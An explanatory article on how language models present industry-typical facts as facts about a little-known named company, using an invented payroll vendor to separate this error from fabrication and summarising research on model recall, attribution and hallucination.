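# When language models attribute industry-level facts to a named company

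## What the error is, with an example

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of text and answer questions by generating new text. Many people now use them to look up what a company sells, what it charges and who runs it. The training text may include thousands of relevant pages about a famous firm, but it contains almost nothing about most firms and a great deal about their industries. When asked about an obscure firm, a model will often answer anyway, and it may present a description of the industry as facts about the firm.

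*Category misattribution* occurs when a model states something as fact about a named company based only on what is usual in the company's industry. For example, a model may have grounds for the category claim "Payroll software vendors usually charge per employee" but answer with the company claim "Harrow Payroll charges per employee." This is an error even if the company claim turns out to be true.

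### Harrow Payroll

Harrow Payroll is an invented company. Suppose that it is a mid-sized vendor of payroll software with almost no press coverage. The public record on it consists of a one-page website with a list of products and a phone number, an entry in the official company register and a line in a trade directory. A buyer asks a chatbot about Harrow and gets this answer, also invented:

> Harrow Payroll charges a monthly fee per employee. It connects to popular accounting software, and set-up usually takes two to four weeks. Its customers are mainly small and mid-sized businesses. The company has been in business since 2011.

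The answer makes five claims, none of which would surprise anyone who has bought payroll software. The table compares them with the public record and with the facts as Harrow's staff would know them.

| Claim about Harrow | Usual in the industry? | Public source about Harrow? | True of Harrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges per employee | Yes | None | Yes |
| Connects to popular accounting software | Yes | None | No: customers export a file and upload it by hand |
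| Set-up takes two to four weeks | Yes | None | Yes |
| Customers are mainly small and mid-sized businesses | Yes | None | Yes |
| In business since 2011 | No single year is usual | The register, which gives 2014 | No |

The claims about pricing, accounting software, set-up time and customers are based only on knowledge of the industry, so all four are category misattributions, even though three happen to be true. A buyer who relies on the false one, about accounting software, will learn after signing that someone in accounts has to transfer the figures every month. The founding year is different because knowledge of the payroll industry cannot supply a specific year. If the model did not get "2011" from text about Harrow either, the claim is a fabrication.

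In an invented example, the author can decide what each claim is based on, but an outsider looking at claims about a real company has to infer it from the lack of any source about the company and from how well the claim matches common practice in the industry.

AI systems do make errors on the kinds of claim in the Harrow answer. In Searchable's *The AI brand misinformation report*, a vendor survey, more than 1,700 brands graded what AI systems stated about them. Errors were most likely on pricing, funding and finances, and software integrations. The survey does not separate category misattribution from other causes of error, and brands marking false statements have no reason to mark a guess that happened to be correct.

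### Memory and retrieval

Training sets the values of billions of numbers inside a model, called its weights or parameters. The model's *parametric memory* is what it can recall from them without looking anything up. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) measured this memory by giving a model a question and no other text, a task it called closed-book question answering. A *closed-book answer* is one that comes from parametric memory alone.

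The alternative is *retrieval*, in which software fetches documents from the web or a private archive and adds them to the model's input before it answers. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) compared the two approaches, measuring a subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views, and found that retrieved text greatly improved answers about obscure subjects.

Some benchmarks score the two abilities separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus answered 30.6% of closed-book questions correctly, and 73.2% of a set for which it had a search tool. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The two sets contain different questions, so the gaps do not measure what search adds, and both companies have released newer models since. Every closed-book question had an answer somewhere in Wikipedia, which nearly all models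 train on, so even the low scores concern facts that were very probably in the models' training data. Harrow, by contrast, has no Wikipedia article, and its prices may not appear in any training text.

In *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, Havaldar and Santus (2026) asked six models about the industry, founding year, headquarters and key people of some 2,100 real listed companies. They asked each question both on its own and with the opening paragraph of the company's Wikipedia article. The paragraph raised accuracy for all six models, though accuracy tended to stay lower for companies from markets on which the models did badly from memory. The questions were multiple-choice, so the right answer was always among the options, whereas an open question about Harrow gives a model no options to choose from.

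Category misattribution can still happen when a model uses retrieval. A search for Harrow's prices may return a buyer's guide to payroll software and nothing about Harrow, and the model may then present the guide's general prices as Harrow's.

### Base rates

The *base rate* of a property is the share of companies in an industry that have it. Suppose 80 of 100 payroll vendors charge per employee (an invented figure). A model that attributes per-employee pricing to all 100 will be right 80 times without evidence about any one of them, so its accuracy equals the base rate. Accuracy could be lower for little-known vendors if they differ from the well-known ones that appear most often in the training text.

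A model can guess Harrow's pricing from its industry, but not its founding year, because founding years vary much more. In the data that Havaldar and Santus collected, the most common founding year, 1994, applied to 45 of 1,896 records, so someone who always answered "1994" would be right about 2.4% of the time. Those companies come from many industries, and payroll software firms would presumably cluster in more recent decades, but no single year would be nearly as common among them as a common pricing model.

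### Support and truth

An *atomic claim* is the smallest statement in an answer that a reader can check on its own. Checking at this level matters because a sentence can mix true and false claims. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split computer-written biographies into pieces of information and compared each piece with Wikipedia. They found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both supported and unsupported pieces. In the second sentence of the Harrow answer, the claim about accounting software is false and the claim about set-up time is true, so a single verdict on the whole sentence would be wrong about one of them.

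Whether each atomic claim is true is then a separate question from whether it is a *supported claim*, meaning that a source about the company backs it.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a simple test for the second question in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement *s* passes if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the source. The test deliberately leaves out whether *P* itself is right. "According to Harrow's website, Harrow charges per employee" fails because the website lists no prices. "According to a buyer's guide, payroll vendors usually charge per employee" passes, but the chatbot's answer contained the company claim rather than this category claim.

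A statement can be false even when a source supports it, as the statement that Harrow dates from 2014 would be if a clerk had mistyped Harrow's entry in the register. The pricing claim is true but unsupported, which is the more common situation with category misattribution whenever the base rate is high.

In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) got Qwen3-32B to give true but unsupported answers under controlled conditions. The model received tables of five candidates in which one value that could decide the answer was missing. Bronder told it that missing meant unknown, forbade guessing and offered a tool call that would reveal the value. In 64 such cases, the model gave a definite but unsupported answer 21 times. Ten were wrong and eleven were right by accident. When a checking program supplied the missing value, the model corrected all ten wrong answers and kept the eleven right ones.

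The split is nearly even because the design pairs each table with one hidden value that makes the answer right and another that makes it wrong. For claims about companies, the split would depend on base rates. The tasks were artificial, and in a larger run of 512 responses a second model, Gemma 4, never gave an unsupported answer, so Bronder's numbers can't be used to estimate how often chatbots make this error with real firms. But the logic still applies to them. Nothing the model had seen distinguished the ten wrong answers from the eleven that were right by luck, and a score based only on accuracy would have counted those eleven as successes.

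Harrow's sales team might send the buyer a price list the following week that supports the chatbot's pricing claim. The answer would still be a category misattribution, because the model didn't base it on any information about Harrow.

### Hedged answers

"Like most payroll vendors, Harrow probably charges per employee" falls outside the definition because readers can see that the claim is inferred from what other vendors do, and a buyer who cares about the price knows to ask. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) makes the same distinction more generally, treating "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims that an evaluator should not merge. Using "probably" without mentioning other vendors gives the reader less information, but it still avoids presenting the claim as fact.

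Some wording looks like a hedge but expresses no doubt about the company itself. In the Harrow answer, "set-up usually takes two to four weeks" only allows for variation among Harrow's customers. A closing line such as "details may change, so check with the vendor" doesn't help much either, because the reader still can't tell which claims are based on the industry in general.

### Where the description comes from

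Duane Forrester, a search consultant who writes a newsletter about AI search, singled the error out in an article that Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, ran on September 3, 2026. The article's subject is a wider behaviour that Forrester calls substitution: a model with little evidence about a company fills the gap with something better documented. Forrester lists four forms of it, to which the Harrow case adds illustrations:

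- Silent analogy: the model describes a well-documented neighbour under the company's name. Harrow would get the price list of its largest competitor.
- Staleness presented as currency: the model gives old facts in the present tense, such as a Harrow product that the company has since withdrawn.
- Thin evidence handled with the confidence of thick evidence: a claim that rests on a single blog post about Harrow reads as if forty sources agreed on it.
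- Category knowledge applied to a specific company: the model answers a question about the industry and attaches the company's name.

Category misattribution is the last of these. Forrester considers it the hardest to spot because the answer is usually true of the category and so "survives a casual accuracy check". The article gives no data for this, but it follows partly from arithmetic, since a property that is usual in an industry belongs to most of its companies.

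The forms overlap. Forrester's examples of silent analogy include a company's implementation timeline turning into "the category's implementation timeline", which is almost exactly the set-up claim in the Harrow answer. Under the definition used here, that claim is a category misattribution because it is based on an industry norm rather than a particular competitor. Forrester's later piece, *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce a False AI Answer*, describes a related error, entity conflation, in which a system merges two real people or companies and reports facts about one as facts about the other.

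Others had noticed the behaviour earlier. In February 2026 the web agency createIT published *How to Fight AI Hallucinations About Your Brand* (2026), which included a prompt for auditing what chatbots state about a company. The prompt forbade the model to rely on "typical industry patterns or assumptions". Varga (2026), in the May preprint *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility*, used the term "ghost cartography" for confident output about a thinly documented organisation when the content comes from neighbouring subjects, including adjacent industries. The term covers category misattribution and much else. Varga's experiment on 100 Hungarian firms counted only citations to nonexistent sources, so it did not measure industry facts that a model attached to a company.

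Forrester's article provides none either. Its one worked example is a case of apparently invented sources, a vendor's article containing quotations and report titles that Forrester could not trace. Forrester also discloses running a company on the measurement side of this business. Such a company stands to profit from the article's main advice, which is to repeatedly sample what models state about a company, across many questions. The description may still be right, and the Harrow case suggests that the error is real enough to define. But the article contains no figures on how often any of the four forms occurs. Forrester ends by asking readers to send in examples, because "there is no good public collection of them yet".

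## How to tell it apart from fabrication and other errors about companies

Someone who doubts a statement about Harrow can look for what would explain it, such as a document about Harrow, a common practice among payroll vendors or a competitor's price list. The procedure below gives the order for these searches. It covers one atomic claim at a time and skips claims already hedged in the answer.

### A procedure for one claim

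1. Does a source about this company back the claim as stated? If so, it is a supported claim. A source does not count if it contradicts the claim, describes another firm or covers only the company's past.
2. If not, is the claim usual in the company's industry? If so, it is a category misattribution.
3. If not, does the claim match a particular competitor, an older state of the company or a firm with a similar name? If so, the model has probably described the wrong firm or the wrong year.
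4. If nothing matches, the claim is a fabrication.

In the Harrow answer, the claims about pricing, accounting software, set-up time and customers all stop at question 2, because they have no public source and are typical of payroll vendors.

The founding year takes longer to check. The register gives 2014, not 2011, and no single founding year is usual in the industry. The checker then has to see whether 2011 is the founding year of a well-known competitor, an earlier business behind Harrow, or another firm with "Harrow" in its name. If a firm called Harrow Payments had opened in 2011, the model would most likely have mixed up the two. In the example, none of these match, so "2011" is a fabrication.

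That last label depends on how thorough the search was. If an old trade-fair brochure gave Harrow's founding year as 2011, the claim would be supported, though still false. It is therefore safer to write "no source found" than "no source exists".

The checker asks whether a claim describes the industry before asking whether it describes a competitor, because large competitors mostly follow industry practice. In the reverse order, nearly every category misattribution would look like a description of some competitor. A match with a competitor is informative when the detail is rare, such as a base fee of $37 a month that only one vendor charges.

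### Hard cases

The procedure does not check whether a claim is true. A Harrow employee would probably mark the pricing claim correct, but its label stays the same because the model had no access to what the employee knows.

The procedure can also miss the error. If Harrow's website did list per-employee prices, the claim would pass question 1 even if the model had never processed that page and had based the claim only on what is common in the industry. An outsider can confirm that a source exists but not that the model used it.

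Some sentences contain more than one claim, and each claim needs its own label. "Harrow charges $8 per employee per month" contains a pricing method that is common in the industry and an exact price that may not be. If the $8 price can't be found in any source, at a competitor or in an older price list, the pricing method is a category misattribution and the price is a fabrication.

Other claims fit two explanations equally well. Suppose Harrow charged per employee until last year and has since moved to a flat fee. A chatbot that still describes per-employee pricing may be repeating an old page about Harrow or attributing the industry's usual pricing to it. The procedure labels the claim a category misattribution because the question about the industry comes first, but the checker should also note the old page.

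A model may also start from the wrong industry. Entrepreneur's *AI Just Told a Customer Something False About Your Company. Now What?*, an opinion piece by the owner of a digital PR agency, calls this "category drift" and gives the example of an assistant describing a consultancy as a software vendor. If a chatbot took Harrow for an accounting firm, it might say that Harrow audits its clients' books. Payroll software vendors don't usually do that, so the claim would be classed as fabrication, even though it clearly comes from the accounting industry. It helps to repeat question 2 for the industry that the answer assigns to the company, and to record the wrong industry as a separate error.

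The same article also lists mistaken identity, in which a model attributes the lawsuits or reviews of a similarly named business to the company. It gives no counts for either error. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) documents a name collision in research on computer code. A model recommended a package called pywfm for reading oscilloscope files, but the real package of that name does something unrelated. Similarly, finding a company's name in a register doesn't show that the model's description belongs to that company.

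Dasu and colleagues also found a close parallel to category misattribution. They gave 17 models impossible programming requests, many of which named packages or features that do not exist. When models went along with such a request, most of the code tried to install or call something nonexistent and would have failed. In 18% of these cases, though, the model wrote ordinary working code and attached the fictional name to it. Checking this code against the official list of packages would reveal no problem, since everything it calls is real. The Harrow answer similarly attaches a company's name to a sound description of payroll software, but Harrow exists, so some of the description may be true of it.

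### MirageBench, a parallel with people

No published benchmark sorts claims about companies in this way. The closest parallel is MirageBench, a benchmark from *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) that tests what chatbots state about users they know little about. It has 150 personas, each with a profile of 15 attributes. The model gets only three facts about each persona, phrased as remarks by the user, which typically reveal an occupation and one or two hobbies. For example, one persona is a software engineer in Seattle who went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat named Pixel.

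Twelve models from seven families then each did six tasks per persona: write a dating profile, plan a weekend away, write a letter of recommendation, choose a birthday gift, describe the user's home and name the user's main source of stress. A thirteenth model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged the answers by splitting them into 143,616 claims about the users and giving each claim one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example | Mean share of claims | Nearest term for companies |
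|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user revealed | Enjoys rock climbing, from the remark about last weekend | 25.9% | Supported claim |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step beyond it | Might be a night owl, from a remark about watching anime until 4 a.m. | 32.5% | Supported claim, if an ordinary reader would accept the step |
| Stereotype | Relies on what is typical of a group | Has a modern, functional apartment, because the user is a software engineer | 10.5% | Category misattribution |
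| Fabricated | Has no basis in the evidence | Wants to meet someone with a passion for adventure | 31.1% | Fabrication |

Sun and colleagues use "over-inference" for both stereotype and fabricated claims. Over-inference accounted for 41.6% of claims on average, and between 35% and 49% for every model. A claim that went beyond the three facts counted as over-inference even if it agreed with the persona's full profile, because a real assistant would not have access to that profile. By the same principle, Harrow's true pricing claim is an error.

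To check the judge, a human annotator labelled 400 of the claims, 100 from each of the judge's categories, without knowing the judge's decisions. The annotator and the judge chose the same label 89.8% of the time (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.863). On the simpler question of whether a claim was over-inference, they agreed 95.0% of the time (kappa 0.900). With only one annotator, these figures don't show how often people would agree with each other.

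Of the 41 disagreements, 13 were about whether an error was a stereotype or fabricated, more than for any other boundary. In one case, a user had mentioned knitting, a rare parrot and improvising on the piano, and the model added that the user drinks coffee and sits in coffee houses. The judge labeled this a stereotype, while the annotator labeled it fabricated. Checkers will face the same problem at question 2 when they rely on their impressions of what is usual in an industry. A base rate, where one is available, is more reliable.

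The boundary also affects what the averages mean. Sun and colleagues describe "warm lighting, comfortable seating, a few plants" as pure invention because nothing connects these details to the user, yet comfortable seating is common in apartments. In the letters of recommendation, 40.4% of claims were fabricated and only 7.8% were stereotypes. The paper attributes this to convention, since such letters are expected to praise leadership and mentoring. Much of this "fabricated" material is therefore typical of apartments or recommendation letters, if not of the user's occupation. Under the procedure for companies, some of it would move into the category column, so the three-to-one ratio of fabricated to stereotype claims should not be carried over.

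The overall rate doesn't apply to companies either. The models had instructions to be specific and personal, and some of the tasks practically required invention. Over-inference reached 57.8% when models described a home they had no information about, but fell to 27.0% for the birthday gift, where they could draw on a stated hobby. A buyer who asks what Harrow charges wants a fact and hasn't encouraged the model to invent one. The judge also had all the evidence, in three sentences, whereas nobody can list everything a model retained about a company from its training.

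Asking models to label their own claims was an unreliable way to compare them. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, the lowest share of the twelve models, while the judge classed 48.7% that way, the highest share. Kimi K2.5 classed 58.2% of its claims as over-inference, compared with 43.1% from the judge. For most models, though, the labels gave a fair indication of which of the model's own answers contained more over-inference.

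### Is ordinary fabrication random?

In the Search Engine Journal article, Forrester proposes another way to separate the errors. Forrester argues that ordinary hallucination is random and that better models produce less of it, while substitution is systematic, with a model drifting from an obscure company towards a well-documented neighbour every time. If that were right, a checker could ask the same question repeatedly and treat a stable answer as a sign of substitution.

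*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) supports part of this. It uses "confabulations" for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details, such as the random seed (the number that fixes the chance element in generating text). It treats consistent errors as a different problem with different causes, such as a misconception common in the training data.

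A fabricated detail may change when the model is asked again. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking a model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) calls a birthday an arbitrary fact, meaning one whose truth cannot be determined from the training data. Harrow's founding year is also an arbitrary fact. If "2011" is a fabrication, asking again may well produce 2009 or 2016, while the answer about pricing is more likely to stay the same.

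But many fabrications are stable. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on trivia and science questions and drew 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. An error counted as self-consistent if all the answers meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. This fits Forrester's view that progress removes one kind of error faster than the other. The paper doesn't establish what caused the self-consistent errors, though, so they may not have been substitutions.

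Invented names can even recur across companies' models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected nearly 200,000 pieces of code from five models and found 2,282 package names that did not exist when the models produced them. All five models had invented the same 104 names. More than half of the 104 followed a recognisable pattern, differing from a real package's name by a single character. Most names were less widely shared. On average, two models had only about 22% of the names on their combined list in common. Newer models had not clearly improved. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names in their code were invented, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024.

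Forrester lists fake citations as an example of random hallucination, but the researchers named in them are disproportionately prominent and male. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in scientific papers and estimated how many nonexistent ones had appeared since language models came into wide use. When an invented title was attributed to a real researcher, that researcher had on average 68.8% more publications than researchers credited in comparable real references. The names were also more often male, by 6.4 percentage points.

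Forrester therefore overstates the contrast. Repeating a question can help, since a founding year that changes between answers is probably fabricated. But a stable answer could come from the industry, a competitor, an outdated page, a common misconception or a fabrication that follows a pattern. Category misattribution can also produce varying answers. If half of payroll vendors charged per employee and half charged a flat fee, a model relying on industry-level facts might alternate between the two.

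### When an inference from the industry is legitimate

Reasoning from an industry to one of its members isn't a mistake in itself. Logicians call it default reasoning: drawing a conclusion from a rule that has exceptions, and withdrawing it if new information shows that the case is one of them. The rules are often generics, sentences such as "Birds fly" that state a general pattern without "all" or "most". Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of such reasoning. The simplest, defeasible modus ponens, goes from "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" to "Tweety flies". Applied to Harrow, it runs:

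> Payroll software vendors charge per employee. Harrow is a payroll software vendor. So, presumably, Harrow charges per employee.

Other patterns in the study cover when to drop such a conclusion and when to keep it:

- Direct evidence defeats it. If Harrow publishes a flat fee, the general rule no longer matters.
- A rule about a narrower group overrides one about a wider group, as "Penguins don't fly" overrides "Birds fly". If vendors that serve private households charge flat fees and Harrow is one of them, the narrower rule applies.
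- Two rules of equal standing can cancel out. In the textbook case, Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not, so nothing follows about Nixon. The same would happen if Harrow belonged to two kinds of vendor with different pricing habits.
- An exception in one respect leaves other conclusions alone. A three-legged dog is still presumably hairy, and Harrow's lack of a link to accounting software is not enough to cast doubt on its per-employee pricing.

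The last rule fits companies less well than dogs. Kirkpatrick and Sterken note that people often resist a default conclusion about an individual known to be an exception to other rules. That caution may be sensible with companies, since a vendor that departs from its industry in one way may do so in others. A model with almost no information about Harrow also cannot tell whether any of the exceptions apply.

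A generic statement doesn't reliably show how common something is. People accept "Ducks lay eggs" although only females do, and "Canadians are right-handed" counts as false in this literature although most Canadians are. A buyer's guide may reasonably state that payroll vendors offer free trials even if many do not. For a guess about Harrow, the share of vendors that offer them matters more than whether the general sentence sounds right.

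The best models in the study were good at default reasoning, and Claude 3 Opus was right 96.5% of the time on the 15 least controversial patterns. Models had more trouble judging how strongly the premises supported a conclusion. On the simplest pattern, they correctly accepted the conclusion as a reasonable default 80.5% of the time on average, but when asked whether the premises guaranteed it, they correctly said no only 25.1% of the time. Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that models either read "Birds fly" as "All birds fly" or fail to distinguish a default from a guarantee. Some may just tend to answer yes. The study isolates the step at which a fair guess becomes an overstatement, but its 28 models are now old and were answering yes-or-no questions about premises in the prompt, so it can't explain what a current chatbot does with Harrow.

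MirageBench suggests that the form of the request affects this step. In a separate task, Sun and colleagues asked the same models to list what they could infer from the three facts and to mark each item as stated or inferred. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these items incorrect, far below the over-inference rates in the writing tasks. The comparison is imperfect because a model making a list can keep to easy inferences, while a model describing an apartment has to supply details. Still, the models had the same facts about the same personas both times.

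## Why a model gives the industry's answer under the company's name

For a chatbot to tell a buyer that Harrow charges per employee, the industry's usual pricing has to be the model's most probable answer to a question about Harrow, and the model has to give that answer instead of saying it doesn't know. Researchers have studied both steps, but mostly with invented words, people, films and songs. Their material includes companies only occasionally, so applying their findings to Harrow takes a lot of inference.

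### When the rest of the question outweighs the name

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token based on all the text so far. A question about Harrow's software would read the same for any other payroll vendor except for the name.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, studied what happens to the distinctive part of a question in this situation. *Knowledge overshadowing* is the tendency of frequent training patterns to suppress rarer ones that share the same wording. The paper defines it with two groups of training statements:

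- Frequent statements combine some shared wording X with distinctive wording *a*, and have the answer A.
- Rare statements combine the same X with different distinctive wording *b*, and have the answer B.

A model that has learned both groups should answer B when a prompt contains X and *b*. Overshadowing occurs when it answers A. In terms of probability, the model should rely on

> p(answer | X and *b*)

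but this degrades towards

> p(answer | X),

the probability given the shared wording alone. For that wording, the most common answer is A.

Suppose one page in the training text mentioned Harrow's manual file uploads, while thousands of pages described other vendors' direct links to accounting software. The wording about payroll and accounting software is X, Harrow's name is *b*, the manual upload is B and the direct link is A. If the name loses its influence, the model answers A and wrongly says that Harrow has a direct link.

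The paper includes a few examples from well-known models. When asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, the Chinese model Qwen named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, apparently because it gave more weight to "machine learning" than to "African". When asked who wrote a paper with "scaling laws" in its title, DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese model, named Kaplan, who wrote a different, better-known paper on the subject. Each example is a single case, and nobody outside the two companies can check how often the relevant phrases occur in the training text.

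### The log-linear law

Zhang and colleagues needed full control over the training text to measure the effect, so they trained models from scratch on strings of randomly chosen tokens and varied one quantity at a time.

*Relative popularity*, P, compares the sizes of the two groups. With *m* frequent statements and *n* rare ones,

> P = m / n.

If the training text had 50 statements about other vendors' accounting links for every one about Harrow's, P would be 50.

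*Relative length*, L, compares the whole prompt with its distinctive part, both counted in tokens:

> L = (length of X + length of *b*) / length of *b*.

If a question has 20 tokens, two from the company's name and 18 from the shared wording, then L = (18 + 2) / 2 = 10. This may be too low for Harrow Payroll, because "Payroll" also appears in text about other vendors. If "Payroll" counts as shared wording and "Harrow" is one token, L = (19 + 1) / 1 = 20. A descriptive company name therefore gives the model less information about which company is meant than the name's length suggests.

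The outcome measure is the *relative hallucination rate*, R, which is the probability that the model answers A when B is correct, divided by the probability that it answers A when A is correct. Dividing adjusts for how well the model learned A, the frequent answer. If a model answered A in 30% of cases where B was correct and 90% of cases where A was correct, R would be one third.

Zhang and colleagues found that R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity, including model size S, the number of parameters:

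> R(P) = α log(P / P_c)
>
> R(L) = β log(L / L_c)
>
> R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

The other symbols are constants fitted to the results. Because of the logarithm, each doubling raises R by the same amount. Going from 2 frequent statements per rare one to 4 raises R as much as going from 50 to 100. Counting "Payroll" as shared wording raises R by β log 2.

The tests covered P from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100, and models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues then trained existing models further on artificial facts in ordinary English. The law, fitted on the random strings, predicted the error rates on these facts with an average relative error of 8.0%.

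One of those English examples involves a company. Five statements about various events had the answer "Dubai", and one about the toy-car maker Majorette moving its headquarters had the answer "Istanbul". Models tended to give the dominant place regardless of the event. However, the statements' answers were arbitrary, and the paper has no separate results for companies.

The length of a question also seems to affect how a trained model answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, put the chance of finding a dead cat alive in Schrödinger's box at 0%. When a longer description of the box still called the cat "dead", it answered 50%, as in the usual version of the thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive. A long question full of general remarks about payroll might similarly lead a model to give Harrow's name less weight, though nobody has tested this with companies.

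We can't calculate Harrow's error rate from the law because its constants come from the experiments, and Zhang and colleagues note that they could not accurately count how often a piece of knowledge occurs in large, messy collections of real text. A more basic problem is that Harrow's prices may not be in any training text. In the controlled experiments, the training text always included the rare fact, so the model had something to suppress. If Harrow's prices are missing, *n* is zero, P has no value, and the model has only the shared wording to draw on. A buyer would see the same answer either way, but it is overshadowing in the strict sense only if the prices were in the training text.

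The measure also leaves out lucky guesses. R counts answer A only where A is wrong, whereas most category misattributions may well be true.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models generalise popular patterns too widely. They support this with an upper bound on a model's error on the frequent statements, which falls as *m* and L grow, while R rises. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the bound covers how well the model learns the frequent pattern, not what happens to the rare one.

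### Correct answers without recall

Correct answers can also come from the general wording of a question. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where the author was born, or it may have gone by the Swedish-sounding name. Their method, PRISM, builds separate test sets for four situations:

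- *Generic language modelling*: the continuation doesn't state a fact, as in the middle of a story.
- *Guesswork*: the model gives a fact of the right type, such as a city, but the answer changes when the question is rephrased.
- *Heuristics recall*: the answer is stable, but a superficial cue in the name or the wording explains it.
- *Exact fact recall*: the answer is stable and correct, the subject is well known and no such cue explains it.

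An answer counted as stable if it was among the model's three most probable continuations for at least five phrasings of the question.

For the heuristics set, Saynova and colleagues took invented names from an online generator and checked that none matched an entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The names included 500 companies, and the models had to give a place of founding for each. The training text was unlikely to contain facts about subjects that don't exist, so a stable answer had to come from something other than such facts. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, gave Canada as the citizenship of the invented Balo Windhair in five phrasings.

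Two kinds of cue matter most for companies. *Prompt bias* means that the prompt's wording suggests the answer, whatever the subject. To detect it, the researchers replaced the subject's name with "It" or "The organisation" and checked whether the answer was still among the ten most probable. *Name bias* means that the form of the name suggests the answer, as a Korean-sounding name suggests Korea. Both could affect answers about Harrow, because a question about a payroll vendor's fees suggests per-employee pricing and the company's name contains the word "Payroll".

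Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 items from CounterFact, a standard test set, that other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. GPT-2 XL answered all of them correctly, but a cue could explain 510 of the answers (42%): prompt bias in 335 cases, name bias in 155 and both in 20. The model may still have memorised the facts in those cases. But about 365 of the 1,209 items concerned subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the facts about them, and roughly half of those items were among the 510.

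Measurements inside the model also support this. In one experiment, researchers cut the connections that carry information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt, where GPT-2 XL produces its answer. The answer's probability fell by about 80% for exact recall but barely fell for heuristics recall, so the model had hardly used the name to produce those answers.

Of the studies on this first step, PRISM comes closest to category misattribution because it includes companies the model can have no information about. But it tests where those companies were founded, not industry norms such as pricing, and it doesn't report their results separately. Its check for prompt bias also worked poorly on this question because models usually complete "The organisation was founded in" with a year, which reveals little about the place they would give by default. The three models tested, GPT-2 XL and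 two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, are old and mostly just complete sentences, with no option to decline to answer.

### How a property spreads within a category

PRISM works backwards from an answer to a likely cue. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) instead created a set of categories and watched models learn it. They made up names for eight entities and a set of properties, and wrote sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly". The entities formed a family tree with three levels. All eight shared two properties, those in each half of the tree shared two more, and each pair of siblings shared another two. No sentence mentioned a category, so a model could learn the grouping only from which entities had the same properties.

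These sentences made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens during 5,000 steps of continued training for two kinds of openly available model, Pythia and OLMo 2.

For the main test, one entity had an extra property that the training text never attached to its closest sibling. Each of the six entities outside the pair also had a property of its own, to serve as a comparison. Sobotka and colleagues then measured how probable each of these properties was for the sibling. Their *induction advantage* is

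> log p(extra property | sibling) − average log p(comparison property | sibling),

averaged over 12 ways of phrasing the sentence. A positive value means that properties spread more readily within a category than across categories.

For companies, suppose the training text describes Harrow and a competitor in similar terms, but mentions per-employee pricing only for the competitor. A positive advantage would mean that the model considers per-employee pricing more probable for Harrow than a furniture maker's pricing terms.

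The advantage was positive in both Pythia with 160 million parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion. The extra property was most probable for the entity that had it in training. It was less probable for the sibling, but still clearly more probable than the comparison properties. When the researchers removed the shared properties from training, the difference between the sibling's two scores vanished, so the shared properties had caused the extra property to spread to the sibling. The researchers repeated each run with three different vocabularies, which makes it unlikely that particular made-up words were responsible.

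In a further experiment, the models learned only the shared properties in training, and the extra property first appeared in the prompt, attached to one entity. After a few repetitions, the models favoured the extra property for the sibling over the comparison properties. By analogy, retrieving a competitor's price list could make a model more likely to attribute the same prices to Harrow, even if it had no earlier information about either company's fees.

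These results show a shift in probability, which may be too small to change what a model writes. The researchers supplied the first word of each property and scored only the rest, so the models never had to answer an open question. The categories were also small and had no exceptions, unlike any real industry. Once the invented sentences stopped, both the individual facts and the grouping faded within a few hundred steps. Text about payroll software keeps appearing throughout training, but text about a firm like Harrow does not. A model could plausibly retain the industry's pattern and lose the company's details, though the study did not test real companies or industries.

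### Do larger models do this more?

The two studies that varied model size reached opposite results. Overshadowing grew with size, while the induction advantage shrank.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Sobotka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a larger model | More overshadowing | Less spread within categories |
| Sizes tested | 160 million to 13 billion parameters | 70 million to 2.8 billion (Pythia), 1 to 7 billion (OLMo 2) |
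| What they measured | How often a frequent answer replaces a rare one | Whether a sibling's property is more probable than an unrelated entity's |
| Was the correct answer in training? | Yes | No, the sibling had no answer of its own |
| Balance of the training text | Five frequent statements for each rare one | Equal numbers at each level of the tree |
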